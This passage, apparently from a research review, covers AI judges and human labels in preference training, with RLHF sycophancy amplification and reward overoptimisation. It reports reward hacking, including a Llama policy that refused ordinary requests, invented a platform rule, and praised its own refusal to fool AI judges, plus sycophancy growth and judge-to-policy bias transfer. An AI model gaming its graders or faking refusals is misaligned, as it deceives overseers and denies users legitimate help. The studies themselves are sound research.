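| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rise in this measure alone doesn't prove gaming. Once the policy stops improving, there are fewer real gains to count, so the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the total. But the weak judge's total reward also kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, and random errors wouldn't explain that. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its earlier gain by the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in rejected criteria.

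Most of the unearned credit came from ordinary mistakes that a careless human grader might well make too. Judges accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a point that the answer never made, or gave credit for discussing roughly the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same.

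A better judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After medical training with the strong judge, the three checking models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

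About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to checking whether claims were true or penalising unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent this. Some patients might prefer the longer answers, but the extra errors still seem like a loss.

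Liu, Yu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and fine-tuned smaller judges to imitate its scores. When these judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy trained on their scores eventually gamed them. The training judge's scores approached the maximum of 9 while the scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and neither a penalty for moving away from the starting model nor detailed rubrics prevented it.

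Judges that learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b seemed to fix the problem, but at least one model learned to game them too. Policies trained with these judges also earned higher and higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, with a sharp rise after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the outputs of one such policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests. Asked for a short essay on personal habits, it claimed that a platform policy forbade such essays, invented the policy's text, and then praised its own refusal. The researchers saw the same strategy in more than 100 outputs. The judge's instructions already included rules against manipulation, and further changes to the wording didn't help.

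The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the small Llama model above several much stronger ones. The other two trained policies did much worse on that benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model. Still, a developer who relied on either gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1 to check the training would have concluded that it had gone extremely well.

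Mahmoud and colleagues, like *Rubric Dropout* (2026), measure gaming on open-ended tasks as disagreement between the training judge and stronger models. This method can miss a trick that fools every model involved.

Human ratings are the obvious way to check whether a model is gaming an AI judge, but few studies of such gaming use them. In a 2024 experiment by Pan and colleagues that did, a language model repeatedly revised essays using an AI judge's scores and comments. The judge's ratings rose while human ratings did not. The model's weights never changed, so this wasn't preference training, but it shows that repeatedly revising work to raise an AI judge's ratings can stop improving it according to human raters.

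### A fixed judge and a changing pool of people

A single AI judge may be easier to learn to exploit than a pool of people. The judge gave more than a million scores in Liu, Yu and colleagues' longest runs, whereas OpenAI's 40 contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. A fixed judge also has the same weakness every time. Suppose a trick fools the judge 60% of the time, but fools only one in ten human raters that often and never fools the rest. It would earn rewards from people 6% of the time on average, a tenth as often, so training should take about ten times as long to find it.

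Human annotators also remember what they have read, so one who saw the same invented policy in answer after answer would probably become suspicious. An AI judge normally sees each answer on its own, so it can't notice the repetition. No experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of judging directly, so all of this is inference from how they work.

The advantage of a human pool is probably smaller in practice, because the policy usually trains against a reward model, which is also fixed until the developer updates it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a frozen reward model based on crowdworkers' choices. Its rate of sycophancy rose from 34% to 68% on a test of whether models stick to correct answers when a user disagrees, so the variety among the crowdworkers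 hadn't protected the reward model. Fresh labels could still correct it between rounds if the people providing them notice the problem.

Developers can make AI judging less predictable too. *Rubric Dropout* randomly varies the judge's criteria from step to step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice, according to *RubricArmor* (2026). Using several different judges might also help, but the invented policies fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which suggests that judges built on different models can share weaknesses.

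## How accurate are human labels compared with AI labels?

On some tasks the best AI judges now label at least as well as a typical annotator, but on others every judge researchers have tried does much worse. The comparison also depends on what "accurate" means, because a source of labels can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Three measures of label quality

The easiest measure is agreement among raters, which needs no answer key. If several people label the same pairs and agree much more often than chance would predict, they are probably responding to something real in the answers. But raters who all favour the longer answer will also agree, and an AI judge that gives the same verdict each time it sees a pair will agree perfectly with itself even if that verdict is wrong.

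Researchers can also compare labels with an expert's verdict or a known answer, which works well when someone can look up a fact or run a program. Matters of taste have no known answer, so researchers usually use the majority vote of several people instead. An AI judge's "accuracy" is then how often it agrees with the majority. Individual people often disagree with the majority too, so the judge's score means little unless it is compared with how often a person agrees with the majority.

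Developers care most about the quality of the model trained on the labels. This measure is the most expensive to obtain, and it also depends on the training method and on who rates the final outputs.

These measures can rank the sources differently. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained some reward models on human labels and others on labels from the language model PaLM 2 Large. They tested both kinds on human choices not used in training, then trained a policy with each reward model and had people rate the policies' answers. For the first two tasks in the table, the policy result is how often people preferred the trained policy to the starting model. For the third, it is the share of answers that people judged harmless.

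| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

Reward models trained on human labels were more accurate every time, but the resulting policies were never clearly better than those trained with AI labels. The small differences on the first two tasks could be due to chance, and people were evenly split when they compared the two policies directly. On harmlessness, the policy trained with AI labels did much better, although an answer that dodges the question also counts as harmless.

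Comparing AI labellers shows the same mismatch between label accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. PaLM 2 Large agreed with human labels on summaries 78% of the time, and the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small only 62.7%. Yet people preferred the policy trained on the smaller model's labels to the starting model 68% of the time, close to the 71% for the policy trained on the larger model's labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that a reward model's accuracy on test pairs may not predict how well it works in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning.

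That 78% is higher than the 73–77% agreement between the human annotators, but the comparison is biased in the AI's favor. The researchers tested the AI only on pairs where an annotator had been highly confident, which are presumably easier.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose three people label the same pair, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

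$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If three people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. With 25 such people, it is right about 98% of the time. If an AI judge is right 70% of the time and makes the same mistakes each time, the majority vote of three copies is still right only 70% of the time.

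Real annotators are in between, because they share some errors. If a confident tone misleads every annotator on a fifth of the pairs, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, then each is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority vote of three is now right only 77% of the time, and adding more annotators cannot raise that above 80%.

A reward model effectively averages labels too, even when each pair has only one, because it learns from many similar pairs. The developer can mostly make up for random mistakes by buying more labels, but more labels with the same bias only reinforce that bias in the reward model.

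Asking an AI judge to label the same pair again is a weak way to improve its accuracy. When Lee and colleagues had their AI labeller reason through each pair several times and averaged the verdicts, its agreement with people fell.

### Noisy people and a consistent judge

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared a variable source of AI labels with a consistent one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model separately on three sets of labels for comparisons covering about 10,000 instructions. The first set came from 16 crowdworkers who had passed a screening test. The second came from 13 simulated annotators, which combined different AI models and prompts, and the researchers flipped a quarter of these labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. The third came from GPT-4 with a single prompt. Crowdworkers then compared each trained model's outputs with those of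 Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Source of labels | How often a label differs from the source's own majority | Agreement with the human majority | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | 66% | 55% |
| 13 simulated annotators plus noise | 43% | below 65% | 43% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 10% | up to 68%, depending on the prompt | 50% |

GPT-4 was far more consistent than the crowdworkers and matched their majority vote about as well as another crowdworker did. But the model trained on crowdworkers' labels won more often. The model's win rate was 44% before this training, so the noisy simulated labels hadn't improved it.

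The human labels had an advantage in this test because crowdworkers also rated the final outputs. A model trained on their labels could learn their tastes, including a preference for long answers. The test used 805 instructions, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the five-point gap is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence of a real difference.

Models trained on the human labels and on the varied simulated labels showed over-optimisation, with win rates that rose and then fell as training pushed the reward higher. Win rates didn't fall for models trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which gives the policy more errors to exploit.

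This result doesn't show that a consistent judge is safe to train against. In that part of the study, the same kind of rater supplied the labels and measured the win rates, so GPT-4 was grading models trained on its own preferences. The lack of a decline suggests that the reward model had learned GPT-4's preferences well. If the policy had learned to exploit GPT-4 itself, GPT-4's ratings would have gone up.

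### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Both studies date from 2023, and AI judges have improved a great deal since. A developer can run a statistical test to check whether a newer judge is good enough.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The developer leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the others. Ties count for both. The developer repeats this for each person and accepts the judge if it passes against at least half of them.

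Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person left out, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge passes against that person if the data show convincingly that

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of AI labels. Suppose the judge does better on 20 of 100 items, the person does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so $\rho^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho^h$ is 0.80, but a lead that small could easily be due to chance. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the judge only has to be less than 10 points behind the person, and these results are strong enough to show that it is.

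Calderon and colleagues use allowances of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Larger allowances for experts make economic sense because experts cost more, but they also make the test most lenient on tasks where expertise is likely to matter most.

They tried the test on ten datasets with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where people compare two chatbot conversations, which is the task closest to preference labelling. But the human raters there agreed with each other only 66% of the time, which makes it hard to show that anyone matches them, so the result doesn't prove that the AI judges were worse than people.

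The test also requires the same people to label every item, which preference datasets rarely provide. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

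The judge may increase disagreement by up to a tenth of the disagreement among people. If people's agreement is 0.28, their disagreement is 0.72, so agreement may fall by 0.072, to about 0.21. If people's agreement is 0.90, it may fall by only 0.01, to 0.89.

### What current judges can label

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including several current commercial ones, on 20 datasets. When the models reasoned before answering, they passed in 35.3% of the combinations of model and dataset. Counting only the best of up to five kinds of prompt for each combination raises this to 47.3%, but choosing the prompt afterwards gives a model several chances to pass. The table compares agreement among three people with agreement when either of two leading models replaces one of them.

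| Dataset | Three people | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of conversations (DICES-350) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Preferences between chatbot answers (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Moral judgments (Scruples) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
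| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasion or loneliness. Gemini raised agreement on preferences between chatbot answers and GPT-5.6 lowered it, so a developer can't assume that a good general model will judge preferences well. Both models lowered agreement on safety, so it is risky to generalise from the Google experiment's good result for harmlessness.

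Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing the test with at least one kind of prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. But Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and at least five of their datasets fall below that, mostly preferences between generated images, videos or voices. When agreement is below 0.1, even a judge that answers at random can pass.

Passing the test also doesn't justify replacing all three annotators with a judge, because the test replaces only one label in three. A judge that is right 75% of the time is more accurate than any one of the 70% annotators in the earlier example but less accurate than a majority vote of three, so replacing all three with that judge loses the benefit of combining their labels. A judge that follows the majority can also pass while ignoring a minority's views. No test that relies on human labels can reveal an error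 that people and the judge share.

The comparison leaves out code and has little evidence on languages other than English. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o chose the better answer only 59.8% of the time on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs that includes programming problems. Newer judges may do much better, but people are not a reliable standard for code either, since Wen and colleagues' paid students misjudged 31% of the original model's programs.

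For many factual and programming questions, whether the rater can check the answer matters more than whether the rater is a person or a model. The human annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 had to use a search engine to verify facts and had a language model run code to test it. They could also consult AI assistants, as long as they made the final decision themselves. Such labels are better evidence than unaided opinions, but they are partly the work of AI.

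### Sending the right comparisons to people

Developers can send each comparison to either people or an AI judge, depending on which is likely to label it more accurately. Miranda and colleagues, who created MultiPref, proposed a version of this routing in 2024. Suppose that 80 of every 100 comparisons are easy and 20 are hard, that an AI judge is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and that people are right on 85% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones. The judge alone gets 88 right. If people label the 20 hard comparisons instead, the total rises to 91. If they label 20 chosen at random, it falls to 87, so the benefit of human labels depends on which comparisons people label.

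The difficulty is knowing which comparisons are hard. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses the reward model's uncertainty to identify them. The reward model scores most answers, and a slower AI judge handles those with high uncertainty. This worked better than sending comparisons to the judge at random, and the paper suggests sending the most uncertain ones to people. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a related method by Jung and colleagues, which escalates comparisons according to a judge's confidence and aims for a guaranteed rate of agreement with people.

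In Skywork-Reward-V2, human labels guide much larger numbers of AI labels. Annotators verify a small set of pairs, and the researchers see which of them the current reward model gets wrong. They then search a large pool for similar pairs and have several language models label those, with related human-labelled examples in the prompt. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people chose, the number of similar pairs they retrieve is

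$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the reward model gets wrong brings in eight more, one that it gets right with 60% confidence brings in four, and one that it gets right with 90% confidence brings in one.

After eight rounds of this, Liu, Zeng and colleagues automatically filtered a much larger collection and ended up with 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them scored 73.4% on JudgeBench, well above GPT-4o, and was also slightly better at predicting real human preferences (70.6% against 67.7%). The researchers report that experiments in which they removed parts of the process confirmed the value of the human annotation.

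Sending people only the comparisons an AI judge is uncertain about can miss errors the judge makes confidently. If it always picks padded answers, for example, it may never flag them for a person to check. People therefore also have to label some comparisons chosen at random. Suppose people and the judge both label 1,000 random pairs, and the judge picks the longer answer 65% of the time while people pick it 53% of the time. The developer learns that the judge picks longer answers 12 percentage points more often than people do, which another 100,000 AI labels wouldn't have revealed. Liu, Shi and Sun point to recent work that gives conditions under which a developer can recover people's preferences by combining a few good human labels with many biased AI ones.

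### Do developers still need human labels?

Supporters of AI labels can cite agreement as well as price. Judges that reasoned before answering passed the newer test in 71 cases, and in 49 of those, adding the judge to the group raised agreement. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge was a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. Lee and colleagues put the price of an AI label at about six cents in 2023, less than a tenth of their estimate for a human one. Some human annotators already secretly ask a chatbot for their labels.

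Other researchers give reasons to keep using human labels. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a paper on product labelling for online shops, cites a comparison across several tasks in which models trained on AI labels consistently did worse than those trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues, despite their own favourable results with AI labels, say that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

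Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what a label should measure. If it should measure which of two condolence messages people would rather receive, people's preferences are the correct answer, and an AI label is a prediction of them. Developers can use millions of these predictions, but they need fresh human labels to find out whether the predictions are still right. Most annotators can be wrong about whether a program works, however, and running it is a better check than asking people or an AI judge. The claim that AI labels can only be checked against human labels is convincing for taste, but not for facts or code.

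The published comparisons mostly use crowdworkers or existing public datasets, so they don't show how AI labels compare with the human labels that leading companies buy. Lambert says that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Labels from a company's professional workforce could be much better, or could suffer from the time pressure and hidden chatbot use that contractors have described.

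## How does a small bias in feedback become a large one in the model?

Many biases in feedback are small. For example, the Chatbot Arena voters that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied split only about 54–46 in favour of the more agreeable answer. A model that copied this split would be slightly too agreeable. But preference training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, so a slight preference in the feedback can become a strong tendency in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens and how large the bias becomes in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

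### From a near tie to a habit

If β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimisation pressure is $b = 1/\beta$, so a weight of 0.1 means a pressure of 10. For each prompt $x$, the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty gives answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi_b(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{b\, r(x,y)}}{Z_b(x)}$$

This is the starting probability times the exponential of pressure times reward, divided by whatever number $Z_b(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

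Suppose raters prefer, 55% of the time, an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer's reward is higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.20b}$, where $b$ is the optimization pressure. A model that agrees 30% of the time starts with odds of 0.43. At a pressure of 5, the multiplier is 2.7, which raises the odds to 1.17 and the rate of agreement to 54%. At a pressure of 10, the multiplier is 7.4, and the model agrees 76% of the time.

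| Agreement before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |
| 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |

A model that starts out equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, and trains at a pressure of 1, ends up agreeing 55% of the time, the same rate at which raters prefer agreement. At higher pressure, it agrees more often than that. A model that starts out almost always correcting the user changes much less in absolute terms, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

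The example assumes that only agreement affects the reward, that the 55% preference holds for every such pair, that the reward model has learned it perfectly from unlimited labels, and that training finds the best possible policy. In practice, raters also value truth, and training would amplify a slight preference for truth in the same way. If raters preferred the correction 55% of the time instead, a pressure of 10 would cut agreement from 30% to about 5%.

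The general result covers any behaviour. Let $g$ be 1 when an answer shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(g,\; e^{b\,r}\right)}{Z_b}$$

The covariance is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have more weight than those that don't. A behaviour therefore grows if it is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers, even if raters aren't rewarding the behaviour itself. For example, if agreeable answers are also better written, the model can become more agreeable because raters like good writing.

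Best-of-N selection has a matching result, in which the change is

$$N\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than this one. With the same starting rate of 30%, and agreement still the only difference in reward, a correction can win only if all $N$ answers are corrections. For four answers the probability of that is $0.7^4$, or 24%, so best-of-4 selection also produces agreement 76% of the time. The size of the reward gap makes no difference here, because selection uses only the ranking. With real answers, other differences in reward would blur that ranking, and a small gap would matter less.

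### Which biased labels produce a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues also derive the kind of rater bias that produces a reward gap. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. For each such mixed pair, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs the starting model would produce:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right]$$

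If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when $B$ is positive. If it doesn't, a positive $B$ guarantees that they do as long as it is large enough compared with the formula's error. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the formula is wrong by one percentage point on average, $B$ has to exceed about 0.11. The 0.20 in the worked example is above that threshold, but it would be too small if the average error were two points, because the threshold would then be 0.22.

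$B$ can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose they prefer it 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but in the tenth pair the agreeing answer endorses something so absurd that they reject it 99% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet $B$ is −0.09 because the near-certain loss in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preference in the other nine.

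The average reward determines what happens only under very weak pressure. Stronger pressure gives increasing weight to the highest-scoring answers. In this example, the policy soon stops giving the absurd answers, while the mildly preferred ones keep gaining. Agreement starts to grow at a pressure of only about 0.1 and has risen from 30% to 96% at a pressure of 10, although a developer who checked only the average reward would have expected agreement to fall.

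### Reward gaps in practice

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are by adding a user's mistaken guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the facts, then scored them with three open reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The largest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, did no better than one with 0.4 billion.

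They then had a different model answer the prompts and applied best-of-N selection. Where the gap favoured agreement, the model agreed more often as $N$ grew, and where the gap favoured correction, it agreed less often. This supports the theory, but the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and choose the winners, so the test mainly shows that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's. They also told the answering model to agree or to correct, which may have changed the tone of its answers as well as their content, so some of the measured gap could come from the reward model scoring encouraging answers higher.

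On most of the prompts, then, stronger optimisation should make a model less sycophantic. This may help explain the mixed results in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three families of open models after each stage of training. On three sycophancy benchmarks, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. On a test of whether models flatter people who ask for advice, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between pretraining and the end of supervised fine-tuning, then changed by at most four points during preference training. One of the largest later increases, from 82% to 94% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came after preference training, when the model was learning from tasks that a program can check.

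Other researchers put more of the blame on preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models which found that alignment tuning amplifies sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models rarely abandon a correct answer under a bare challenge until after post-training, but post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Fine-tuning examples can also come from models that have already been through preference training, so a bias that raters caused in one model may reach another through fine-tuning. The stage-by-stage results show that preference training needn't make a model much more sycophantic. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that sycophancy will grow only where the reward favours agreement.

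### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the policy agrees with a false belief. For each prompt, the smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{br}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over its corrections. In the first worked example, this is simply the reward gap of 0.20. If the gap favours correction, the penalty is zero. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalty produces the one closest to ordinary preference training, so it should preserve as much as possible of whatever else training improved.

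They prove this mathematically but haven't trained a model with the penalty. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also describe a single penalty that limits agreement on average.

The penalty requires a way to detect agreement, and the developer must know which of the users' beliefs are false. People often endorse a claim by choosing what to emphasise, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to endorse claims in ways the detector misses. The penalty also only stops agreement from increasing. A model that already agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time would continue to do so, which is a serious limitation if most sycophancy comes from earlier stages of training.

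### When the reward rises and quality falls

So far this section has assumed that the reward model copies its raters perfectly. Real reward models make mistakes of their own, and strong optimisation exploits those too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 OpenAI paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured this effect. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against those models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

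If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The first formula means that best-of-N selection loses its entire gain at twice the distance at which quality peaked. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

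Larger reward models and more labels allowed more improvement before the decline. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model, so in this experiment it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Ordinary random error can't explain the decline. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. Half of the reward gained through optimisation would then be noise, but the other half would be a real improvement in quality. For quality to fall, some of the reward model's errors must differ from independent, normally distributed noise, for example by becoming large on unusual answers that the policy learns to produce.

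The problem also occurs in methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula of the same form fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

More labels help, but with sharply diminishing returns. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

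$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence from the starting model. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that a developer should let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. The researchers tested the dependence on $M$ with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the formula fitted well even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. However, they used best-of-N selection and a reweighting of existing answers, without training a policy or collecting human labels.

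In both the OpenAI experiment and this one, the gold model defines quality, so the decline comes entirely from mistakes in copying it. More labels can reduce those mistakes, but not a bias that the raters share.

### The same mathematics, different raters

The same formulas apply to users, annotators and AI judges. The outcomes differ because each source has different biases, raters share those biases more widely in some sources than in others, and some raters change along with the policy.

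Users may be especially likely to reward agreement because they rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters sometimes favour agreement because they share a false belief expressed in the prompt, which is most likely when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. They therefore expect this arrangement to produce more sycophantic models than independent labelling, but they haven't tested this. Adding users with opposing views doesn't necessarily help, because the formulas apply to each prompt separately. If people on both sides of a dispute reward agreement with themselves, the model can learn to agree with each side.

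Paid annotators usually judge other people's prompts, but their working conditions can give them shared biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, for instance towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no measurements yet.

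Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for AI feedback based on explicit rules, which might avoid annotators' biases. But many AI judges have learned from human preferences, so they may have the same biases. They can also make a bias worse by applying it more consistently than people do. Suppose a judge has learned a mild preference for agreement but applies it so consistently that it picks the agreeing answer in 90% of mixed pairs. The reward gap is now 2.2 instead of 0.20, and a pressure of 1 is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 79%. Inconsistent human raters with the same mild preference would have picked the agreeing answer less often, which would have kept the reward gap smaller.

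A judge can also pass on a preference that doesn't appear in the text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge scored them. The judge was the same base model as the policy, but had been instructed or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal. Its score was the probability it assigned to the text, rather than an ordinary verdict on quality. In 17 of 48 settings, the policy's preferences shifted measurably towards the judge's animal.

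The reason is again a covariance. The judge's preference for an animal slightly affected which strings it scored highly, and some of those strings also moved the policy towards that animal. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and they usually didn't change which animal the policy named when asked. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, so the risk may be greatest when the judge is the model being trained or one closely related to it.

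### When a model judges itself

A fixed judge keeps the same bias while the policy changes. If the policy also becomes the next judge, each round can strengthen the bias. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which the model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. In this version, the formula for the best policy implies that a round at a pressure of 1 squares the odds between any two answers.

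Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. After one round of judging itself, it gives A 69% of the time, after two rounds 84%, and after three 96%. A fixed judge that kept the model's initial preference would bring A only to 84% after three rounds. Self-judging therefore helps when the answer the model already favors is correct, but makes the model wrong more often when that answer is a mistake.

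Experiments with self-judging have had mixed results. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early and influential example, had a model score its own answers and trained it on those scores with repeated rounds of DPO. The model got better at following instructions and at judging, though the researchers expected the gains to level off. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of answers about images on pairs it had made and labelled itself. The judge improved on two outside benchmarks by an average of 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later one, with no sign of compounding errors over four rounds.

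Performance has sometimes fallen in longer runs. The image-question system in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) trained on questions and answers it had generated itself. Its score on one benchmark peaked at 78.5 in the sixth round and fell to 72.3 in the seventh. The paper attributes the fall to the declining quality of the generated data.

*RecurSE* (2026) trained a judge together with a checker that assessed the judge's work. Both improved for the first 130 steps, and the share of the checker's assessments that were exactly right rose from 21.5% to 48.2%. By step 200 that share had fallen to 36%, although the judge's accuracy was still rising slightly, to 75.9%. A developer who watched only the judge's accuracy would have kept training while the checker got worse.

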